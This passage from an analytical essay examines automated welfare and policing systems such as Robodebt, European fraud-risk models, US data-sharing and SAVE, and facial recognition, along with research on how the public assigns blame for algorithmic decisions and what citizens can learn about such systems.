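Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal was the first body with legal authority to reject Robodebt's method. On 8 March 2017 one of its members ruled that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and others made similar rulings. The Department of Human Services corrected those claimants' debts but ignored the reasoning and kept using the method for another 32 months. It didn't appeal, which would have made the cases public because the tribunal published only its higher-level decisions, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.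 Other people with averaged debts therefore had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had rejected such debts.

Cases in the Federal Court had more effect, though the department tried to avoid a ruling there too. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, officials recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case. The lawsuit had also led them to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, who said that averaging couldn't establish a debt without other evidence. The government then conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

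Press coverage led to a quicker but much smaller change. In February 2017, after two months of bad publicity, DHS paused averaging for people who hadn't completed their reviews and required a manual step before anyone averaged a claimant's pay. The pause ended in August, and the Attorney-General's Department notes that in later years DHS still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66% of its debt calculations. The manual step did little good because the person doing it had to apply the same wrong rule.

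Australia's ombudsman made matters worse, largely because officials misled him. They first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a false explanation. In his April 2017 report, he said the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted this against critics for the next two years. In 2019 he removed a section on legality from another report after the head of the Department of Human Services objected. The Dutch ombudsman identified the problem in 2017 but couldn't get the tax administration to change.

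Legislators were most useful when they kept asking for documents, as Omtzigt and Leijten did, or demanded a wider review, as the congressman Sander Levin did over MiDAS. An Australian Senate committee criticised Robodebt, but ministers dismissed the criticism. Elections were the last check to take effect, and Australia got its Royal Commission only after a change of government in 2022, more than two years after income averaging had ended.

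Publicity usually prompted the first response, and court rulings ended the practice in Australia and the Netherlands. In Michigan, the lawsuit and the press reports came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more. Court rulings also depended on unusual claimants, who had to understand a debt that the letter didn't explain, find a lawyer, and keep going after the department had offered to drop the demand.

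### Fraud-risk scoring now

Several European agencies use statistical models to choose which claimants to investigate. A high risk score doesn't usually stop a payment by itself, so these systems are less drastic than Robodebt. But an investigation takes time and causes stress, and some agencies suspend payments until it ends.

France's family benefits agency uses a model to score more than 13 million households. Campaigners who obtained the code of earlier versions found that low income, unemployment and receiving a disability allowance while working all raised the score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to ban the system. The agency replied that it uses the model to find payment errors, not fraud, and that errors are more common among people whose circumstances change often. That is probably true, but it also means that a government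 can write complicated rules for poor people, find more mistakes in their claims, and then investigate them more often because of those mistakes.

Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that Denmark's national benefits agency used dozens of models, including one to detect unusual living arrangements among people claiming as single and another that used data on foreign ties and citizenship. Amnesty warned of discrimination against migrants and people with disabilities. The agency disputed the findings and said that citizenship was not sensitive personal data.

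In 2018 Sweden's inspectorate for social insurance concluded that a model for checking parents who claimed pay to look after sick children didn't treat people equally. The social insurance agency rejected the criticism and kept using the model. Six years later journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed the inspectorate's data and found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. The agency again defended its checks as lawful.

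In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In its own fairness analysis, released after a freedom of information request in late 2024, DWP found that the system selected people at significantly different rates by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP said this raised no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision. Staff can prevent a wrongful refusal, but only after the claimant has been delayed and questioned.

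Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, with input from outside experts and a panel of claimants, and tested it before relying on it. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported in June 2025 that the first version wrongly flagged too many applicants with migrant backgrounds. After the designers corrected for this, a live pilot showed bias against Dutch nationals and women instead, and the model found problems no better than caseworkers did, so the city dropped it. This is encouraging evidence that an agency can catch a bad model early if it measures the results and is willing to lose its investment.

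A British error in 2025 resembled Robodebt more closely. The tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after Home Office travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Many had only been on holiday. The records often lacked the return journey, as when a family from Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. HMRC had dropped the payroll check it had used in the pilot, and it expected parents to prove they still lived in Britain. Journalists reported the problem in late October. Within weeks HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and said it would contact parents before stopping their money.

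That error was corrected far more quickly than Robodebt's, probably because parents who had been home for months could see at once that they had been wrongly classed as emigrants. Few people could have worked out that a Robodebt demand for $7,020 came from dividing a salary from five years earlier by 26.

### Mistakes by caseworkers

People make many of these mistakes without software. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings even where an investigator was involved, which shows that human involvement alone was a weak safeguard. This figure isn't a fair test of people against computers, because the software had flagged those cases first and they may have differed in other ways from the cases it decided alone. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all the cases they decided, and British tribunals now find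 for the claimant in 65% of PIP hearings.

Caseworkers can also be harsh or prejudiced. Considine and colleagues note that job centres often feel degrading to the people who have to attend them, and some claimants find an online service a relief. Ranchordas warns against responding to the Dutch scandal only by making more individual exceptions, because these can conflict with consistency and equal treatment.

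People and software failed together in Britain's Carer's Allowance. Someone who cares for a disabled relative loses the whole week's allowance if they earn even slightly over a limit. Computers at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) alerted staff to possible breaches, but for years staff left many of the alerts unchecked, so small weekly overpayments grew into debts of thousands of pounds. An independent review by Liz Sayce found in November 2025 that since 2015 DWP had also given staff faulty guidance on averaging irregular earnings. The government promised to re-examine around 200,000 cases. Averaging was a remedy for these carers because it can keep someone with fluctuating pay under the limit, though the same calculation had wronged another group of claimants.

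A mistake in guidance or code affects far more people than one caseworker's misreading of a rule. It should also be easier to reverse for everyone at once, but an agency can correct the case of each person who complains and leave the rule unchanged, as DHS did.

### Whether the system corrected itself

People who trust elections and law can point out that all three practices ended while ordinary democratic institutions continued to operate. Claimants sued their governments and won, journalists published what they found, and inquiries compelled officials to testify, whereas an autocracy might have kept the money and concealed what it had done.

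But the delay did lasting harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands, and believed there had been other such deaths. Refunds also came too late for people who had borrowed, or gone without, to pay debts they didn't owe. The correction took five years, so it is much stronger evidence that law can eventually bind a government than that a government responds to the people it is harming.

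Lawyers, a compliance officer and a Dutch legal adviser all saw the problem early, but none of them could stop it, so the pessimists are only partly right that correction depended on people inside the agencies. Their warnings later let investigators prove what the agencies had known. Without Colleen Taylor's warnings and the lawyers' memo, DHS could have claimed much more plausibly that nobody had realised. An agency that replaces such people with software loses both the warning and the record of it, although keeping them achieves little if managers can ignore what they report.

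Some remedies deal directly with the delay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings, opening the rules in automated systems to independent experts, and giving officials a legal duty to help the ombudsman. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only "in principle". Publishing the rulings would probably have helped most, because any claimant's lawyer could then have used the March 2017 decision while DHS was still sending letters.

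## Whom voters blame for a decision made by a machine

Elections did little to stop the wrongful decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. Voters can correct a government only if they blame a bad outcome on someone they can vote out. A claimant who blames the computer for a refusal has nobody to vote against, and a minister who expects claimants to blame the computer has less reason to check what it does.

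### Three ways to avoid blame

Hood (2011) sorts politicians' and officials' strategies for avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies change how people see a failure. A politician can win the argument, declare the matter closed, change the subject or keep a low profile. Agency strategies change who is formally in charge, usually by delegating. Policy strategies change what an organisation does so that critics have less to attack, for instance by replacing judgement with a fixed procedure.

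The grading of England's A-levels in 2020 shows how an algorithm can help a government deflect blame in three ways. The pandemic had stopped the exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, and lowered nearly 40% of them. The formula spared officials from defending each grade separately, and the regulator's independence put some distance between the formula and ministers. After protests, the government abandoned the results within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then blamed the formula itself, telling pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The education secretary had asked for grades to stay in line with earlier years, though, and the algorithm had done roughly that. Ofqual's head resigned and the department's top civil servant lost his job, but the education secretary kept his for another year.

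Johnson's remark was reactive blame avoidance, since it came after the failure. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish this from anticipatory blame avoidance, which politicians practise before anything has gone wrong. Anticipation probably matters more for automation because it can influence which systems governments build. A minister who fears blame might choose an outside supplier, or insist that the software only advises. Albania's virtual minister gives the public a figure to blame, although the prime minister remains responsible for it.

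### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal crash

These strategies work only if the public accepts them. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this with a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. The man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. About 2,800 Americans rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

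Respondents blamed a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 0.8 points, or 9% of the scale. They blamed a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice about 6% more. Advice from a probation officer made a similar difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it.

These effects are small, and they didn't change how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but could easily have arisen by chance. The algorithm probably made little difference. Many respondents thought the judge should have relied more on his own judgement, and some commented that judges "hold the office".

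Blame also depended on trust in experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents who trusted experts most blamed him about a third more than those who trusted them least. A politician who overrides software might therefore lose standing with some voters and gain it with others.

Officials may expect software to protect them from blame more than it would. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright, who found that in borderline bail cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from software made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. If so, officials could defer to software to avoid blame even though voters would hold them just as responsible.

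### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments have found that machines do reduce blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about errors by government authorities. Participants blamed the authorities less if AI had made the error or helped to make it. Telling participants about the victim's deservingness increased the blame, so press stories about sympathetic victims might offset some of the reduction.

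In the Netherlands, however, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that its 2,483 respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by people.

The difference might be due to the countries themselves. Chinese citizens can't vote out their national government and may be reluctant to criticise it, but the same reluctance should apply to errors by human officials. The Dutch had seen a cabinet resign over childcare benefits, and may have learned to look for the people behind a system. Testing these explanations would require an experiment that used the same questions in both countries.

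Some of the disagreement may depend on whether the machine acts or only advises. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants solved puzzles that affected another person's pay. Each could let their own score count or delegate the task to another participant or to an algorithm that made errors about as often as people did. The affected person could then reward or punish that choice with real money. When the delegate did badly, people who had chosen a machine were treated significantly better than those who had chosen a human.

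In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), where the machine only gave advice, participants held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but didn't punish them differently. Together with the experiment on judges, this suggests that people may shift some of the blame to software when it does the job itself, but little when a person makes the final decision. Tao and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since their respondents were also more forgiving of errors that AI had only helped to make.

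If the pattern holds, a minister who wanted to avoid blame would gain more from full automation than from software that advises staff. An official with real power to refuse the machine's decision could then protect citizens by catching mistakes and by giving the public someone to hold responsible.

People also seem to care about motive. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* describes eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. Nobody suspected the judge in the drunk-driving story of prejudice, so an algorithm couldn't excuse him in this way. But the Dutch experiment also concerned discrimination, and the public body got no such benefit. People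 may expect more of a government than of an employer.

Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that respondents assigned a public body more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. A government could therefore avoid some blame by buying the software, even if its own officials chose the supplier and approved the result.

In 2019, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson told 1,460 American adults about an algorithm that helped a local government decide which children were at risk or which defendants to release before trial (*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*). Some also read that the algorithm was biased, that officials couldn't explain its advice, or that it left too little room for human contact. Reading about bias made people feel worse about the government's use of the algorithm by 1.5 points on a scale from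 −10 to 10, a third of a standard deviation. The drop was 1.1 points for unexplained advice and 0.8 for too little human contact.

Conservatives initially liked the algorithms more, but news of bias affected them about as much as it affected liberals. A government that uses a biased system might therefore lose support among both groups. However, nobody read about a biased human official, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

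### Blame and language models

Research on language models has so far mostly concerned private decisions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI.

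They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and had to divide the fault again without it. In 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates it, they moved part of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company.

If voters reason in the same way about public services, they could shift blame from the software to the caseworker who used it or the claimant who misunderstood the form, which would benefit ministers. But none of the four parties in these cases was a government. The jurors' percentages also had to add up to 100, so they couldn't assign more blame to every party at once, as Ozer and colleagues' respondents could.

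*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* studies people who delegate decisions rather than those who judge them for it. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could involve ChatGPT, which took much longer. About 35% did, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Selfish people may have been more likely to choose ChatGPT, but involving it may also have made a selfish choice feel easier. An official might likewise be more comfortable refusing a claim through a machine, whatever the public later thinks of it.

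Participants in all these experiments learn exactly what the machine did, which voters seldom know. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how observers noticed that the Trump administration's tariffs matched a formula that several chatbots suggested. Nobody has proved that a chatbot was the source, but people could blame the president either way, because the tariffs were highly visible and obviously his policy. Voters may never notice a small change in how software assesses benefit claims, in which case they would blame neither the software nor the minister.

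### What happened at the polls

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and stayed on as a caretaker government. Prime minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, came first in March with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The four parties in the outgoing coalition also formed the next government. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had done much to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9.

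Some politicians did face penalties, but from their parties and colleagues rather than from voters. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been minister of social affairs during several of the worst years, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party shortly before the cabinet resigned. The cabinet's resignation may even have helped Rutte by "drawing a line" under the affair, one of the presentational strategies Hood describes.

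The victims were too few to punish the government at the polls without the support of many people whom the tax administration had treated well. It took about 69,500 votes to win a seat in 2021. If each of the roughly 40,000 recognised victims had a partner, and both had stopped voting for the VVD, the party would have lost little more than one seat.

The election result can't show that other voters didn't care about the scandal. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and the VVD might have won more seats without the scandal. Angry voters also had no obvious party to vote for instead, since Labour had shared power with the VVD from 2012 to 2017 and parliament had supported strict rules against fraud.

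The effect may also have come later. Pieter Omtzigt, the other MP who had pursued the scandal, belonged to a governing party at the time. In 2023 he founded his own party, which promised better government and won 20 seats that November. Sandra Palmen, whose internal warning the tax administration had ignored, joined the government in 2024 as the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. But Omtzigt also campaigned on migration and the cost of living, and his party lost all its seats in 2025.

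Australian voters re-elected the Liberal-National Coalition in May 2019, more than two years after the press reported Robodebt's false debts. They voted it out in May 2022 under Scott Morrison, who had been minister for social services when officials designed the scheme. Labor had promised a Royal Commission into Robodebt, but voters were also thinking about the cost of living, climate change, the pandemic and Morrison himself, so his defeat doesn't show how many of them blamed him for the scheme.

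A by-election in July 2023 came closer to a test. Stuart Robert, who had publicly defended the scheme as a minister, had left parliament, and his former constituents in Fadden voted eight days after the Royal Commission published its report. His party kept the seat and increased its share of the two-party vote by nearly three percentage points. But Robert wasn't standing, and his party was now in opposition, which often helps in by-elections. A better test would compare how the vote changed in places with many false debts and in similar places with few.

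None of this shows that software protected anyone from blame. Officials applied the Dutch rule themselves, and the governing parties still returned to office. Voters may fail to punish wrongful benefit decisions for reasons that have little to do with machines, such as the small number of people affected or voters' suspicion of claimants.

### When a record makes blame easier

Automation could also make it easier to find the person responsible. Suppose 500 caseworkers decide 100,000 claims a year, and some refuse twice as many as others. A minister quietly issues stricter guidance, and refusals rise from 30% to 32%. She can say that this year's claims were weaker or that a few offices have been too harsh, and either explanation would be hard to disprove.

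If one program made the decisions, a change log like the one Caputo proposes could trace the 2,000 extra refusals to a new version and show who had approved it. A journalist could then explain what happened and name the minister in one sentence.

Schmitz and Bryson think AI can strengthen accountability, but they point out that digital systems don't automatically keep the records this requires or protect them from later changes. They call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat the machine as able to bear it. They also warn that the belief that AI is unaccountable can be self-fulfilling, since an agency that believes this may buy an unaccountable system.

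Blame can help bring out records of how an automated decision was made. In *The Blame Game*, Hood argues that blaming isn't all bad, because it can help establish who was responsible. A minister who blames an algorithm invites people to ask who approved it, and the officials or suppliers she accuses have a reason to produce the emails. In the lawsuit over the cancelled humanities grants, the judge could quote the exact question that a DOGE employee had put to ChatGPT, which she couldn't have done with an official's unspoken reasons.

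A record can also point to the wrong person. It may show that a caseworker clicked "approve", but not that she had forty seconds to read the file. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. To avoid this, the record would also have to show who made the decisions above her, such as setting her workload and accepting the expected number of errors.

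Somebody also has to use the record to hold the minister to account. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which citizens regarded people as more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account. An automated audit might find those 2,000 refusals overnight, but the finding would probably do the minister more political damage if an auditor or an MP presented it before the election.

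## What the state can see of citizens and what citizens can see of the state

A record of how an agency decides helps voters only if someone outside the agency can obtain and understand it. Agencies face fewer obstacles in learning about citizens. They already hold many records about citizens, and software now lets them use records that no one would have had time to read before.

### Legibility

Legibility is how well one party can observe and understand another. The political scientist and anthropologist James Scott popularized the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). The economist Coyle (2022) quotes his definition, which involves "a viewer whose place is central and whose vision is synoptic", meaning one who sees the whole at once.

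Scott argued that governments reduce people and places to simple records so that they can act on them. A tax collector can't use everything the villagers know about their land, such as who may graze animals on it after the harvest. He needs a map that gives each field one owner. Fixed surnames, standard weights and censuses serve the same purpose. Without these simplifications a state couldn't vaccinate children or pay pensions, but officials can forget how much the records omit. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because their tables counted only timber. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away what kept the soil healthy.

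The worst social disasters that Scott studied also required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. So his theory doesn't imply that a democracy that knows a lot about its citizens will mistreat them. It does suggest that citizens need ways to challenge the state, and those depend on what they can find out about it.

AI makes it much cheaper for the state to gather and compare information about citizens. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to compare one person's immigration file with their tax records. Doing this for a million people would keep about 100 officers busy for a year, and few agencies would pay for that. The expense therefore protected people somewhat, even where no law did. Ordinary database software can now make the comparison overnight if both files use the same identifiers. AI can also match records without shared identifiers, and language models can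 extract facts from letters, case notes and recorded calls.

In principle, a program that can read free text could simplify people's circumstances less. It could use the sentence in which a woman with arthritis describes her bad weeks, where an older program needed a ticked box. But agencies usually turn what a model reads into a score or a category, so her account is still simplified, at a stage she is less likely to see. Ranchordas's *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* describes how, as service counters close, government becomes invisible to citizens and officials come to see citizens as data points.

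### America's merged databases

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give officials chosen by him or by agency heads "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records. The order, the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), required agencies to share and consolidate their records and to withdraw guidance that prevented this. Trump also demanded data from every state programme that receives federal money. A bill introduced that December, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into law.

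The order's stated aim was to find waste and fraud. There is a reasonable case for this, since an agency that can't see another's records may pay a dead person or pay the same claim twice. But the order applied only as far as existing law allowed, and courts have had to decide how far that is. Much of the litigation has been about immigration and voting rather than overpayments.

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) dates from 1986, when Congress wanted a way to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. An official generally looked up one person at a time, and the system could seldom confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. After a separate order on elections in March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected it to Social Security records. D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department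 of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how it works now:

1. A state submits names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, for one person or for many at once.
2. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match its records and whether those records show each person as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead.
3. DHS passes the results to the state.
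4. If the system can't confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the state to contact them, and the state may then ask for proof.

The administration counted some 60 million voter queries by states between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges* (Hutzler, 2026).

As with risk scores for benefit claims, even an accurate citizenship check can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a state checks 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens. If the check flags all 500 but also wrongly flags one citizen in a thousand, it flags about 5,500 people, and about 5,000 of them are citizens.

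States treat those people differently. Utah wrote to more than 5,000 voters whose citizenship it couldn't verify, and in October 2026 it sent ballots listing only federal offices to over 4,000 who hadn't replied. As with Robodebt, failing to reply counted against the recipient. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 voters two days before early voting began, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). Officials there have since confirmed that all citizens can vote while the state resolves the queries, but some recipients may have thought they couldn't.

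In June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the changes to SAVE broke three laws, including the Privacy Act (Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026)). In September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the system run during the appeal, and thought the challengers would probably lose. The government had argued that SAVE doesn't disqualify anyone and only reports to states whether it can confirm citizenship (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*). That is formally true, but a state that can't see the underlying records has little besides SAVE's flag to base its decision on.

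Other courts have been stricter. The Justice Department has lost at least 23 cases in which it tried to make states hand over voter data, and in October Sooknanan ruled that sending such data to DHS was illegal, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

Tax records have had legal protection since the Watergate scandal. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully. ICE first had to supply an address for each person. But the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. An appeals court kept the policy blocked in September 2026,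 but the IRS had disclosed about 47,000 addresses before a judge first stopped it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* records that the government then told ICE to restrict the data and eventually return or destroy it.

Judges also depend on officials to tell them who has seen which data. In 2026 an appeals court lifted an injunction that had limited DOGE's access to Social Security data, without deciding whether that access was lawful. By then the government had admitted that earlier testimony in the case was wrong. Staff had used an unapproved server and might have exposed data on about 1,000 people (MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount*). The court couldn't consider this because it had to judge the injunction on the evidence available when the injunction was issued.

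### Immigration enforcement

ICE agents use an app called ELITE, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, to find people they may deport. It combines about a dozen sources, including immigration records, criminal records and addresses, shows possible targets on a map, and gives a "confidence score" for the accuracy of its information, according to La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026). Federal law requires a published privacy assessment for new technology of this kind, but the one DHS links to for ELITE dates from 2019, before the agency acquired the app. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) also reported that new employees could use ELITE before they had passed background checks.

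ICE also awarded Palantir a contract of about $30 million in 2025 for a broader platform, ImmigrationOS, meant to show people's movements and visa overstays in near real time (Expansión's *Palantir, la polémica tecnológica que trabaja con ICE, llega a México* (2026)). A related agency has built a "data lake" that includes tax, employment, biometric and medical records, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*.

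Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that software like his protects privacy because it can restrict each official to certain records and log every search. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* quotes him as saying that the state then sees "only what ought to be seen". The argument has some merit, since paper files offer no such control. But if the agency itself sets the permissions and reads the logs, outsiders learn nothing from the logs.

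Copies of shared data are also hard to trace. In December 2025 a judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people that went beyond his order, and ICE passed it to Palantir (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). Palantir says it has purged the file. ICE later found that six of its own users still had copies, and an official couldn't promise that the agency had found every version (Attack of the Fanboy, *ICE was ordered to delete Medicaid data on millions of people*, relaying court filings).

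Data sharing of this kind can eventually leave the state with less information, because people who fear that a tax return or hospital form will reach ICE have a reason not to fill one in.

### Police cameras and crime forecasts

British police use live facial recognition in public places. A camera films people as they pass, software converts each face into a set of numbers, and officers receive an alert if the numbers are similar enough to those for someone on a watchlist. An officer then compares the faces and decides whether to stop the person.

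The Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025 covers 203 deployments of facial recognition cameras in London. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced just over 2,000 alerts, of which 10 were false, and police made 962 arrests. That is one false alert for roughly every 300,000 faces, or one for every 200 alerts. Both rates are far lower than in the early London trials, when most matches were wrong, but neither includes wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the 10 false alerts were for Black people, which is worrying, though 10 cases are too few to measure bias.

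The software that police use to search stored custody photographs has performed worse. In tests that the government published in December 2025, at one setting it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

Even when facial recognition is accurate, someone still has to decide who belongs on a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The government began consulting on one in December 2025, while planning to increase the number of camera vans.

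Predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, has a poorer record. Los Angeles and Chicago had abandoned well-known systems by 2020. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than 1 in 200 were right. Forecasts can also be self-confirming, because police record more crime where they patrol more.

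Since February 2025 the European Union has banned the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Forecasts of where crime will happen remain legal. Britain has no such ban. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three quarters of British police forces used some form of predictive policing, and the government is paying for a map that is meant to be predicting crime by 2030.

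### What registers leave out

Citizens can see much less of the state than it can see of them. Entries in Britain's official algorithm register cover what each tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and what part staff play. Departments can leave out tools or details if publication would harm security or help people commit fraud. An entry needn't include the source code, and many give no error rates for different groups.

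The Dutch register is larger, with more than 1,000 entries by 2025, but registration has been mostly voluntary. Central government bodies reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found in 2024 that only 5% of them were in the register.

Even a complete register might not reveal a serious mistake. An entry describing Robodebt as software for comparing declared income with tax data would have been accurate but would not have revealed the averaging.

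### What a refused claimant can obtain

A woman in England whose claim for Personal Independence Payment fails can find out a good deal about her own case:

1. The decision letter tells her how many points she scored for each activity and why. She can ask for the health professional's report.
2. She normally has one month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider.
3. She can request the personal data that DWP holds about her, such as notes of telephone calls. DWP usually has a month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. It may withhold a fraud-risk score if disclosure would make fraud harder to detect.
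4. If software alone made a significant decision, she has a right to know that, to contest it and to have a person look at it. These rights don't apply if a case manager was meaningfully involved.
5. She can look for the software in the public register, and make a freedom of information request for figures on how it treats claims like hers. DWP can refuse if the answer would take too long to compile or would hinder the prevention of crime.
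6. If she appeals, DWP has to send her and the tribunal the evidence behind its decision.

A citizen may have to object to a decision before she sees her file, because the reply to her data request can take as long as the time she has to ask for reconsideration.

In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino says that someone facing an automated decision should be able to find out why similar cases were decided differently, raise facts that the system ignored, and challenge how officials tested and monitored it. The woman can tell a tribunal about her bad weeks, but she can't see other people's files and would probably need a charity or a lawyer to get the test results.

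### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

Companies sometimes refuse to reveal how their software works because it is a trade secret. In the best-known court case on this, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a six-year prison sentence given by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. The defendant, Eric Loomis, could see his score and his answers to the program's questions, but not how the program weighted them, because its maker kept that secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and said that a score couldn't be the deciding factor, but these safeguards help little if a judge can't tell whether the score is wrong.

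Houston's school district used a secret formula to evaluate teachers, some of whom risked losing their jobs. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let the teachers' case go ahead because they had no way to check their scores for mistakes. The district later settled.

European law now gives more weight to explanation. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian who couldn't get a mobile phone contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that people in this position must receive an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

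That right comes from data protection law and covers automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an official relies on a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems for deciding benefits. But the EU has postponed its rules for these uses until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the new right will probably be of little use before then.

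### Why source code may not explain a decision

In September 2025, Spain's supreme court ordered the government to give Civio, an investigative organisation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found years earlier, without the code, that the program refused some eligible people, such as certain widowed pensioners.

Readers can understand a fixed rule fairly well from its code if they also have the settings, such as the £1,100 figure for reasonable living costs. They can learn much less about a statistical model this way, because its behaviour comes from the data used to train it. Rotterdam used such a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The model had 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, and the effect of one answer could depend on several others. Journalists from Lighthouse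 Reports and *WIRED* understood it only because they also obtained the trained model and could test it on invented people. They found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch could raise someone's score.

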